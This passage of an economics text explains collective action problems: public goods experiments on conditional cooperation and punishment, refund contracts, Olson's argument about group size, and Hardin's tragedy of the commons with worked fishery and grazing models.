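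At both returns, a selfish player should give nothing in any round, since the players knew there would be ten. The payoffs also rank in the same order, so in theory the difference in returns should not matter. In practice, cooperation collapsed when giving cost 70 cents on the dollar and barely changed when it cost 25. Talking also helped more than the theory would predict. In an experiment that Robyn Dawes and colleagues published in 1977, contributions rose from 31% to 71% when players could discuss the decision beforehand, although talking did not change the payoffs.

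In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tried to explain the early giving and the later decline. They had 44 students at the University of Zurich play the four-person game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Each student had 20 tokens, and the return was 0.4. Each chose a gift as usual, and also filled in a table showing how much she would give for every possible average gift by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group the computer applied one student's table, chosen at random, so the answers could cost real money.

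A selfish player should enter zero in every row. Thirteen of the students, or about 30%, did. Twenty-two, or half, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Most conditional cooperators were not especially generous. Only four matched the others exactly, and 12% of the entries in this group's tables were above the others' average.

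The sample of 44 students was small, but *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) later reported similar proportions, classing 55% of participants as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders.

These proportions can explain why giving declines, because one free rider is enough to lower a group's contributions even if the other three players match perfectly. Suppose one of the four never gives, and each of the others gives whatever the rest of the group averaged in the last round. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees the others giving 12, 12 and 0, and so gives 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6. If 30% of people are free riders, only 24% of randomly chosen groups of four will have none. In real groups, the tendency to give slightly less than the others lowers contributions further.

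Another explanation is that many players misunderstand the game at first and learn from experience that they earn more by keeping their tokens. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the two explanations across 237 public goods games and favoured this one. The Zurich students had all answered ten test questions about the payoffs correctly before they played, which counts against simple confusion in that experiment. But someone can calculate payoffs correctly and still not see which choice earns the most. The two explanations imply different ways to restore cooperation. Conditional cooperators would give again if they trusted the others to give, whereas players who have only learned what earns them more would need different payoffs.

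### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players punish a free rider directly, rather than by withholding contributions from the whole group. In their experiment, 112 Zurich students played the same four-person game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw each other's contributions and could then assign penalty points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30 in total.

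Punishment is also a public good. It costs the punisher tokens and most of the benefit goes to others, so selfish players would always leave it to someone else. The experimenters also made it hard for punishers to benefit in later rounds. Some students got new partners at random every round. The others stayed in the same anonymous group, but the computer listed their partners' gifts in random order, so nobody could build a reputation. The table shows average gifts out of 20 tokens.

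| Groups | Punishment possible? | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New partners each round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same partners | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same partners | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fixed partners, 82.5% of the students gave all 20 tokens when they could punish one another, while 53% of the same students gave nothing when they could not. Players received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In the fixed groups, 89% of those punished for giving less than 20 tokens gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

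Higher gifts did not immediately make the players richer, because punishing used up tokens for both the punisher and the punished player. From the fourth round on, groups with fixed partners earned more with punishment than without it, and by the last round they earned about 20% more. Groups that changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. Players also gave some punishment points to generous players. In a questionnaire, students suggested possible reasons for this, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than the others, and revenge by free riders who expected cooperators to punish them.

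A much larger study suggests that the gain in earnings is unreliable. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, and only some could chat or reward one another. The researchers ran each version with and without punishment. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. In a second wave, which tested new versions several times each, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

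The effect of punishment varied widely between versions of the game. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The best predictor of the result was whether players could communicate, and it mattered partly by changing the effects of other features. For example, it affected how much more effective punishment became in longer games. Punishment can sustain giving, as Fehr and Gächter showed, but a group can't assume that adding it will leave its members better off overall.

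The prediction that nobody contributes is wrong in the first round of most public goods experiments, but it is close to right in the last round if the return on contributions is low. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments without punishment in which 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. The prediction can be badly wrong when the return is high, when people can talk, or when free riders face a penalty.

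The prediction fails partly because it assumes that players care only about money. The experimenters set the payoffs in money, and in those terms the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional cooperator also cares about doing her share when others do theirs, so for her the game is closer to a stag hunt. She will give if she expects the others to, but some of them do care only about money, and for them the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

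### Taxes, exclusion and refunds

The most direct remedy is to make people pay. In the four-person game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping her 20, whatever the others do, so a fine of more than 12 would make giving her best choice if it were sure to be imposed. A tax of 20 spent on the project would leave everyone with 32, and all four would vote for it. Agreement is harder when people value the good differently. Suppose a lamp would cost three neighbours 30 each and is worth 60 to Ann, 20 to Bob and 20 to Cleo. The lamp is worth 100 in total and costs 90, but Bob and Cleo would each lose 10 and would outvote Ann.

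In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised taxes that remove the reason to lie about such values. Under Clarke's version, anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs the others. Without Ann's report, the neighbours would not buy the lamp. Buying it leaves Bob and Cleo 20 worse off between them, so Ann pays a tax of 20 on top of her 30 and still comes out 10 ahead. If Bob claimed that the lamp was worth nothing to him, he would stop the purchase and save himself 10. But he would cost Ann 30 and save Cleo 10, so he would owe a tax of 20 and end up worse off than if he had told the truth. The drawback is that the money from the tax has to leave the group, because if Bob and Cleo received what Ann paid, they would have a reason to change their reports to make her pay more.

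Exclusion works by turning a public good into a club good. A broadcaster that scrambles its signal can make viewers pay, but it then shuts out people who could have watched at no extra cost. Suppose a programme costs 120 to make, ten viewers value it at 15 each and another ten at 5 each. At a price of 5, all twenty would pay, but the broadcaster would collect only 100. At 15, it collects 150 and covers its costs, but the second ten lose a programme worth 50 to them in total. James Buchanan noted in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that excluding anyone from such a good once it exists is inefficient, but here the broadcaster could not cover its costs without doing so.

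A group can also ostracize free riders. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which selfish players who can expel defectors keep cooperating until the last round, even though they know when it will come. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. Exclusion only works on people who value what the group can take away.

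An assurance contract relies on voluntary payments but protects people from paying for a project that doesn't go ahead. The organiser sets a threshold and refunds everyone if pledges fall short. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 25 to each of four people. Each can pay in 20, and the project goes ahead if at least three do. If all four pay, each gets 5 back and so pays 15. The table shows Ann's gain or loss.

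| Others who pay | Ann pays, no refund | Ann pays, with refund | Ann does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The refund removes the risk in the first row but leaves the temptation in the last, where Ann can let the other three pay. Setting the threshold at four removes the temptation too. Ann then gains 10 by paying if the other three do, and loses nothing by paying if they don't. But a threshold of four gives everyone a veto, so a person who values the project at less than 15, or who is holding out for a smaller share, can stop it. People who expect the project to fail also have no reason to pay, since they would be equally well off either way.

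In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed fixing that last weakness with what he called a dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises that if the project fails, everyone who pledged will get a bonus. With a bonus of 2 and a price of 16 each, Ann gains 9 by pledging if the other three pledge and 2 if they don't, so pledging is her dominant strategy. If all four pledge, the organiser pays no bonuses and keeps 4 as profit. But the organiser has to guess what the project is worth to each of them. If one of the four values it at less than 16 and expects the others to pledge, she will refuse, and the organiser will owe the other three their bonuses.

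## Olson: how the size and make-up of a group matter

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. Many political scientists in the mid-twentieth century had assumed that they would. Olson compared members of a large association to firms in a competitive market. The firms all want a high price, but each produces more as long as another unit sells for more than it costs to make, so the price falls. A firm that cut its own output to keep the price up would sell less and get the same low price as the others. Someone who pays dues to a lobby with thousands of members is in much the same position, because her money makes no visible difference to what the lobby achieves.

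### When one member will pay

Suppose a shared good would bring a group a total gain of V and cost C. A member who receives a fraction F of the gain will pay the whole cost herself if

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

If a good brings the group a total gain of 100 and costs 20, a member is better off paying for it alone only if she gets more than a fifth of the gain. In a group of four equal members, each gains 25, so any of them would be 5 better off paying alone than going without. In a group of ten, each gains only 10, so nobody would pay alone, even though the group would be 80 better off with the good.

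The make-up of the group matters as well as its size. Suppose one of the ten gains 30 and the other nine share the remaining 70 equally. The first member now pays the 20 and keeps a net gain of 10, while the others get about 7.8 each without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries seemed to pay too much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO. The large member could threaten to withhold the good unless the others contribute, but she would lose more than any of them if she did, so the threat is hard to believe.

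A "large" member is one with a large stake in the good, which may depend little on wealth. Israel spends a bigger share of its income on defence than its much richer ally, the United States, because it has more to fear from its neighbours. Olson also acknowledged that the largest member may not pay the whole cost. Paying leaves her poorer and free-riding leaves the others better off, so the others may want to contribute too.

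Most groups must also decide how much of the good to buy. Suppose each unit brings the group a gain of 40, and T units cost 20 + T², where the 20 is a start-up cost. The group does best with 20 units. A member who gets a fraction F of the gain keeps buying until her share of the next unit's benefit, 40F, equals the cost of that unit, 2T. She therefore buys 20F units, provided her share of the total benefit covers the total cost.

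| Equal members | Units one member would buy | Her gain after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 380 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

Once one of the four has bought 5 units, none of the others has a reason to add more. To reach 20, they would have to split the cost of every extra unit in the same proportion as its benefits, which for equal members means a quarter each. Under any other split, someone pays a larger share of the cost than she gets of the benefit, and she will want to stop before 20.

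### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain by supplying some of the good even if she had to bear the full cost. The group of four above is privileged, and so is the group of ten with one large member. A privileged group will probably get the good without any organisation, although it can fail if each member waits for another to supply it.

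In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough for each to notice whether another contributes. The ten equal members could be such a group. Three of them could split the cost of 20 and each come out 3.3 ahead, but they would have to agree on which three. If one stopped paying, the other two would see their costs rise and might stop as well, so each has a reason to keep paying. Olson thought such a group might or might not succeed, and that theory alone could not settle which.

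In a latent group, no single contribution has a noticeable effect on anyone else. Suppose a thousand people share a gain of $100 and split the cost of $20, so that each pays 2 cents for a benefit of 10 cents. If one of them stops paying, the cost to each of the others rises by two thousandths of a cent, so nobody has a reason to react. Olson concluded that a latent group will not supply the good unless its members have some incentive to contribute besides the good itself.

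A group's type depends on its members' stakes and on what they can observe, so the number of members alone does not determine it. Olson still thought that small groups had a large advantage. He cited the sociologist John James, who found that subgroups that took action in a large bank averaged 6.5 members, compared with 14 for those that did not. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4 members. This is weak support, because organisations choose the size of their committees for many reasons, such as giving everyone time to speak.

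### Selective incentives and lobbies

Large groups do sometimes act. Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which reward only the people who contribute or penalize only those who don't. An incentive must be worth more to a member than her share of the cost to work. Taxation is the most familiar example. Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary payments, despite the strength of patriotism and the value of law and order.

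Olson used the same idea to explain large lobbies. Under his by-product theory, people join an association for private benefits, and the association spends part of their dues on lobbying. His main example was the American Medical Association. In a survey in Michigan, 89% of doctors received its journal, while fewer than 30% read any medical literature besides it and state society journals. Local medical societies also supplied colleagues as expert witnesses for members facing malpractice suits. University professors had a political association too, but separate learned societies ran their journals and conferences. Olson thought this was probably the main reason professors had less political power than doctors. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two professions also differ in other ways, including income.

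The by-product theory also needs an explanation of why competitors don't undercut the lobby. Suppose a doctor pays $100 in dues for services that are worth $120 to her and cost $70 to provide. She joins even if she doesn't value lobbying, and the association has $30 left to spend on lobbying. A rival that did no lobbying could offer the same services for $80, and she would switch. The lobby therefore needs services that others can't easily match. An outsider would find it hard to supply expert witnesses from among a doctor's local colleagues, whereas another publisher could start a medical journal.

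In Olson's account, business lobbies rely less on such incentives because most industries contain only a few firms. Of 1,247 organisations in an official index of US lobbies for 1946–49, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the costs, which is consistent with the exploitation argument. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of influence, since a hundred small industries form a hundred associations while a million workers may belong to one union. Olson did not think business as a whole was well organised, because it is another large group on questions that affect every industry.

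### Groups that want members and groups that don't

A lobby usually welcomes new members, because they can share its costs without taking much from existing members. Olson called this an inclusive group. Firms that want to keep their prices high form an exclusive group. Customers will buy only so much at a given price, so each sale by one firm leaves less for the others, and each firm would like its rivals to leave the industry.

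The firms that stay, however, need almost complete cooperation. If nine out of ten restrict their output, the tenth can expand and take the sales they gave up. Each firm can therefore hold out for a larger share of the gains, which makes agreement harder. A lobby can usually tolerate people who refuse to join, because non-members enjoy the result without reducing what members get.

Size still affects whether a firm will restrict output on its own. Suppose production costs nothing and a 1% fall in industry output raises the price by 4%. A firm that makes a quarter of the industry's output must cut its own by 4% to cause that 1% fall, so it roughly breaks even. A smaller firm would lose money by cutting back. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, a 1% fall in industry output would have to raise the price by 1,000% before any of them had a reason to cut back.

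The same people can form both kinds of group. Firms that compete for customers welcome one another's help in lobbying for a tariff. Olson noted that labour unions call for working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to keep other workers out of their trades.

### Does a larger group supply less?

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." This combines three claims: a larger group might fall further short of the best amount of the collective good, supply less of it in total, or be less likely to supply any.

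The first two need not go together in the model of private giving described earlier. Each person in that model has 20 and scores her situation by multiplying the money she has left by the amount of the good. With n people, each gives 20 / (n + 1) in equilibrium.

| Members | Each gives | Total supplied | Best total | Each member's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 256 |
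| 9 | 2 | 18 | 90 | 324 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 990 | 392 |

The shortfall grows with the group, as Olson claimed, but the total also rises, towards 20, and members of larger groups are better off. John Chamberlin showed in 1974 that the total rises with group size whenever one person's use takes nothing from another's and people want more of the good as they become richer. The shortfall doesn't always grow with the group, because under a weakest-link rule, identical members who match one another's efforts can reach the best amount at any group size.

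The second claim holds up better when members have to divide the good. Each member of the group of 99 would then get only 0.2, compared with 10 for someone on her own. Even slight crowding matters in a large enough group. If each tenfold increase in membership cuts what a member gets from a given total by about a fifth, the amount reaching each member peaks at 14.4 in a group of nine and falls to about 5 in a group of a million.

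### Is a larger group less likely to act?

The example in which ten people shared a gain of 100 supports the third claim only because the total gain stayed the same, so each person got less than in a group of four. Suppose instead that each person gains 25 however many others do, as might happen with a bridge that never gets crowded. In a group of ten, V is then 250, and each member's share of it, a tenth, exceeds C / V, which is 0.08. Any member would pay the 20 alone, as would any member of a group of a thousand.

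Olson mentioned this possibility in a footnote and called it "surely empirically trivial", because he expected the goods that large groups want to cost far more than they are worth to any one member. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, a 1988 reply by Oliver and Marwell, argued that the obstacle is then the high cost of the good, not the number of people who share it. They thought that political costs often don't rise with the number of people who benefit. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost the same whether it benefits one company or a thousand.

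The economist Vilfredo Pareto gave the example of a trade measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and gives one person a thousand francs. If lobbying costs 50 francs, the winner will pay for it, but none of the losers will pay to oppose it because each has so little at stake. If each of them stood to lose a thousand francs, any of them would have reason to pay, even though the group would be just as large. Such cases therefore don't show that small groups beat large ones, although people often cite them as evidence of this.

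Larger groups are also more likely to include someone with unusually high interest and resources. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer centres deciding whether to join an international network, where one user in a hundred has both the interest and the funds to pay the fee. A centre with 10 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, one with 100 has about a 60% chance, and one with 1,000 is almost certain to. They also considered a $125 program for which users would contribute $5 on average. Buying it takes 25 people if everyone gives exactly $5, but fewer if some are willing to give much more than the rest.

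| Users | Smallest number of contributors needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 7 |

The seven would still have to find one another among 10,000 users. Oliver and Marwell answered that people with unusual resources or strong interests often know each other already, as wealthy donors and political activists do.

Their calculations also treat each person's willingness to give as fixed, but people who would pay if they had to may still wait for somebody else. Suppose everyone gains 25 from a good that any one of them can supply for 20, and they cannot agree on who should do it. If they all pay with the same probability, each must expect to do as well by waiting as by paying, which yields 5. Waiting yields 25 if somebody else pays, so the chance of that must be one in five, whatever the size of the group. The chance that anyone pays is then 36% with two people, 26% with four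 and 22% with ten.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, extended this result to goods that need several contributors. They found that even in the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, larger groups are less likely to get the good. This supports Olson's third claim without relying on shrinking benefits. The result assumes that members can't assign the job to particular people, though even a simply organised group may be able to.

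Repeated play can favour larger groups. In the four-person game with 20 tokens, a player who defects gains 12 at once and loses 12 in every later round if the others retaliate permanently, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. If each token still returns 0.4 to everyone in a group of ten, the threshold falls to 1/6, because each player now loses 60 a round if cooperation ends. If the ten instead share a total return of 1.6 per token, the threshold rises to 0.58. Both figures assume that players notice a single defection, which becomes harder as the group grows.

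The empirical evidence gives little support to the third claim. Oliver and Marwell cite the sociologist Seymour Spilerman, who found that the size of the local black population predicted the black riots of the 1960s in American cities. In another study they cite, the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus protests. Marwell had suggested that if one student in a thousand is ready to demonstrate and it takes ten to start a protest, a university of 2,000 will rarely have enough, while one of 20,000 usually will. These studies measure whether an event happened, so they don't show that larger groups came closer to getting what they wanted.

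Laboratory experiments measure contributions more directly. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, later published as *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), reports experiments with groups of up to 100 people. Large groups provided a public good much as small ones did, even when one person's contribution had almost no effect. This counts against the idea that people stop contributing once their own share makes little difference. But the experimenters had already brought the participants together and explained the project, which is much of the work Olson thought a large group would fail to do.

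### Large groups against small ones

Groups often compete for the same prize, such as a government grant. Esteban and Ray modelled such a contest in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), where a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. They showed that the outcome depends on how quickly effort gets harder as a person does more of it. The table shows the larger group's chance of winning in their model when a group of 40 competes with a group of 10.

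| Personal cost of effort rises with | Winners divide the prize | Every winner enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 20% | 50% |
| The square of effort | 50% | 67% |
| The cube of effort | 61% | 72% |

Only the top-left case favours the small group. If the burden of work rises with the square of the hours each person works, 40 people who each work one hour bear a total burden of 40, while 10 people who each work four hours bear 160. The large group's lighter burden exactly offsets the smaller share of the prize that each of its members can expect. If the burden rises any faster, or some of the prize doesn't have to be divided, the large group is more likely to win.

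Esteban and Ray argue that costs usually do rise in this way when people contribute time, since each hour given up leaves fewer for everything else. Money is different, because a rich firm can hire a second lobbyist for about the same price as the first. Large groups should therefore do better in contests that depend on volunteers than in those that depend on donations. But when the winners have to divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group still expects to gain less than a member of a smaller one, even if the larger group wins more often.

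In this model, members of a very large group each do a tiny amount at almost no cost. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) applies the same cost assumption to an ordinary public good and adds a small fixed cost of taking part, such as the time it takes to read an appeal. If each member's benefit falls enough as the group grows, contributing eventually isn't worth even that small cost. Large groups then fail to supply the good, as Olson said.

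### When size works against a group

The three claims hold under different conditions.

| Claim | Conditions that support it |
|---|---|
| A larger group falls further short of the best amount | Individual contributions add up, and members decide separately how much to give |
| A larger group supplies less to each member | Members have to divide the good, or crowding reduces its value |
| A larger group is less likely to act at all | No member's own benefit covers the cost, or those who would pay can't agree on who should, and organising or taking part is costly |

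Selective incentives can overcome the problem in all three cases, if someone can provide them. Without them, Olson's argument is strongest for a large, unorganised group of similar people who each have a small stake in an expensive good. It is much weaker if a few members have a large stake and already know one another, no matter how many others would benefit.

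## The commons: why shared resources are overused

Members of a group can ruin a shared resource by taking too much from it, much as they can lose a public good by contributing too little. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) imagines a pasture open to all and asks what a herdsman gains by adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin scored as nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, scored as −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss. If there are five of them, the owner bears a fifth of it and comes out about 0.8 ahead, so he adds the animal, and then another. The others reason the same way, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

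Taken literally, these scores describe a transfer. The owner gains 0.8 and the other four lose 0.8 between them, so the group is no worse off. The group loses only if the damage exceeds the animal's value, as it will once the pasture is crowded enough. Hardin thought that a common pasture might work well enough for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept down the numbers of people and cattle, but that ruin would come once society was stable.

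Hardin used the pasture as an analogy for his main subject, the growth of the human population. He thought that people who have many children draw more from nature and from public services, while everyone shares the burden. He argued that appeals to conscience would make things worse, because responsible people would have fewer children and the heedless would gradually outnumber them. The analogy has an important weakness. As Tierney objected in 2009, a herder profits from each extra cow, whereas parents have to feed, house and educate each extra child (quoted in Karpoff 2021, *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*). Parents may still leave some of the burden to others, but they bear far more of it than Hardin's herdsman does.

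Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected." He wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998) that he added the idea just before he first gave the essay as a talk. By coercion he meant more than prohibition. Society bans bank robbery, but it limits parking with meters and fines that make long stays expensive. People grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. Since Hardin required only a majority to agree, such a rule need not be a Pareto improvement. For population, his remedy meant giving up the freedom to have as many children as one likes.

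Hardin also accepted private property as a remedy for overgrazing. He admitted that property and inheritance were unjust, but he preferred injustice to ruin. Nobody can easily fence the air or the sea, so he wanted laws or taxes that would make it cheaper for a factory to treat its waste than to dump it.

### Lloyd's pasture and Gordon's fishery

William Forster Lloyd had made much of the argument in 1833. In his account, an extra cow in a farmer's own field eats grass that his other cows would have eaten, while an extra cow on a common eats mostly grass that would have fed other people's cows. Lloyd wrote that a common also has a point beyond which nobody gains by adding animals, but that the herd is larger at that point than it would be on private land. Hardin later expected the herd to grow without limit.

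Hardin credited Lloyd but, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, did not mention Scott Gordon or Anthony Scott, the economists who usually get credit for the modern theory. In 1951 Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a Canadian government board. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), he found that more and more fishermen were setting more and more lobster traps, but the total catch had not risen in years and the fishermen were poor.

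Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced such problems to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond what it costs to fish. In his model, P is the fish population, L the catch, E the amount of fishing, C its cost and R what remains for the fishermen:

P = a − bL, L = cEP, C = qE, R = L − C.

In words, a bigger catch leaves fewer fish, and the catch depends on both the amount of fishing and the number of fish. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

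L = acE / (1 + bcE).

Suppose a = 1,000, b = 2.5, c = 0.04 and q = 10, and measure fishing in boats.

| Boats | Fish left | Catch | Cost | Left for the fishermen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 333 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 30 | 250 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The fishery does best with ten boats. But nobody owns it, so nobody can keep newcomers out, and boats keep joining until the average boat only just covers its costs. That happens at thirty boats, each catching 10 and costing 10. The thirtieth adds only about 2.6 to the total catch and takes the rest of its 10 from the other boats. The fishermen make no profit from a valuable resource, although plenty of fish remain.

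### A pasture with room for 120 animals

A similar model shows how the loss depends on the number of users. Suppose each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals on the pasture. G animals in total are then worth G(120 − G), which reaches its maximum of 3,600 at G = 60.

Now let several herders decide separately. If the others graze Y animals, a herder with x of her own gets

x(120 − Y − x),

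and she does best with x = (120 − Y) / 2. When n identical herders all do this, each grazes 120 / (n + 1) animals, and the total is

120n / (n + 1).

| Herders | Each grazes | Total grazed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 109.1 | 1,190 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 118.8 | 141 |

Two herders are enough to cause some overuse. As their number rises, the total approaches 120 animals and the value approaches zero. This can happen without destroying the pasture. Karpoff criticizes Hardin on this point, because Hardin treated the tragedy as the ruin of the resource. Gordon's model instead measures the value that people lose while the resource survives.

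A charge on each animal can correct the overuse. If each of five herders pays t per animal, they graze 5(120 − t) / 6 animals in total, which equals the best herd size of 60 when t = 48. This charge equals the loss that an extra animal causes the other herders, which its owner would otherwise ignore. At the best herd size, each herder has 12 animals, so the other four own 48 in total, and an extra animal lowers the value of each of those by 1. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The charge needed would be 30 with two herders and close to 60 with a great many.

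### How overgrazing differs from the earlier games

Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a herder has no dominant strategy, because the best size for her herd depends on how many animals the others graze. She wants 60 animals if they have none, 20 if they have 80, and none if they have 120. The loss from overgrazing also grows with the number of herders, from a ninth of what the pasture could yield with two herders to nearly all of it with a hundred.

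Limiting the model to two choices shows how easily an observer could pick the wrong game. Suppose each of two herders must graze either 30 animals, which is half of the best total, or some larger number.

| Choice | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 or 50 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Chicken |

When both herders graze 50 animals, the pasture is so crowded that either would do better to cut back, even if the other did not. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if defecting means overgrazing a little, but a game of chicken if it means overgrazing a lot.

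A commons differs from a public good in that what one user takes is gone for the others. The formula for grazing has the same form as the earlier one for private giving, but adding people has the opposite effect. More givers made each member better off, whereas each herder earns 400 when there are five herders and 119 when there are ten. The two problems overlap because restraint on a pasture is a public good for the herders. A herder who removes an animal bears the cost alone, while everyone else's animals grow fatter.

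The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) lists narrow self-interest and one-time interaction among the assumptions behind the tragedy of the commons. But neighbours who graze their herds on the same land every summer can retaliate, so the folk theorem applies to them too.

### When the stock has to grow back

The grazing model starts afresh each season, but a fish population depends on how many fish the boats left behind. Three years after Gordon's paper, the biologist Milner Schaefer combined Gordon's economics with a model of population growth. In his model, the population grows slowly when there are few fish to breed or when the water holds nearly as many as it can support, and fastest at half that maximum.

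Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of P tonnes grows by 0.4P(1 − P / 1,000) a year. The table shows what happens if boats take 75 tonnes every year.

| Stock (tonnes) | Yearly growth | Change after the catch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64 | −11 |
| 250 | 75 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | +25 |
| 750 | 75 | 0 |
| 900 | 36 | −39 |

Any stock above 250 tonnes moves towards 750 and stays there. Below 250, the fish can't replace what the boats take, and the shortfall grows each year. A stock of 200 runs out in the eighth year. The same catch can therefore sustain the stock or exhaust it, depending on the stock's size, and an observer could easily miss the difference in the first two or three years. A catch above 100 tonnes would exhaust any stock.

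Collapse is less likely when boats can leave the fishery. As fish become scarce, each boat catches less, and some owners stop fishing before the stock is gone, as in Gordon's model. This protection fails if the remaining fish gather in shoals that boats can still find, if scarcity pushes up the price, or if too few fish are left to breed. Karpoff lists North Atlantic cod, Alaska king crab and Peruvian anchovy among the fisheries that crashed from overfishing.

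Open access also removes the reward for waiting. A fish left in the water is worth more next year, but only to whoever catches it. Karpoff quotes two US government biologists who wrote of Alaska in 1919 that competitors would can any salmon that one canner spared for spawning.

### Open access and common property

The best-known objection to Hardin is that he confused common property with open access. Under open access, anyone may use the resource without limit, whereas common property belongs to a group whose members can exclude outsiders and set limits for one another. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) objected to treating the two as the same in *Common Property as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*. Gordon had made the same mistake before Hardin, when he used "common property" for fishing grounds open to anyone.

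Many historical commons had strict rules. According to the Essex Field Club, a natural history society, a forest officer called the reeve marked the cattle that could graze. He had to check that their owner occupied at least half an acre in one of the forest parishes, and that this land had never been part of the forest's own waste (its uncultivated land). A qualifying owner could graze two cows or one horse for every £4 of rent. Similar rules persist in England. The Foundation for Common Land explains that a 1965 Act required people with grazing rights to register them and state how many animals those rights covered.

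These cases suggest that common pastures survived for so long because of their rules, as Hardin's critics argue, whereas Hardin credited war, poaching and disease. Both explanations can be partly true, and a written rule doesn't prove that anyone enforced it. But if rules did limit the herds, a common pasture could survive in peacetime, when Hardin expected its ruin to begin. The magazine The Land argues in its history of enclosure in Britain that Hardin misread why landowners fenced the commons, though it credits him with drawing attention to who owns the world's resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had governed shared resources well for generations.

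Hardin conceded in 1998 that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He now thought a managed commons might work or fail depending on the details, but that ruin was inevitable in an unmanaged one. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he claimed that a single selfish user is enough to start the decline, because the others lose out and then abandon their restraint.

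The grazing model only partly supports that claim. If four of five herders keep to 12 animals each and the fifth grazes as many as she likes, she chooses 36. The pasture still yields 3,024, much more than the 2,000 it yields when all five graze as many as they like. Most of the damage comes if the other four also abandon the limit, which depends on whether they can punish her or keep her out.

Hardin's argument supports a narrower claim than his essay makes. When anyone may use a resource and nobody limits the use, people will take too much of it even if they all understand the problem, and the loss grows with the number of users. This can physically ruin the resource, but only under further conditions, such as when the stock has fallen past its threshold. The argument does not show that groups cannot manage what they own together, and it gives little support to his conclusions about population.

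### Charges, quotas and private title

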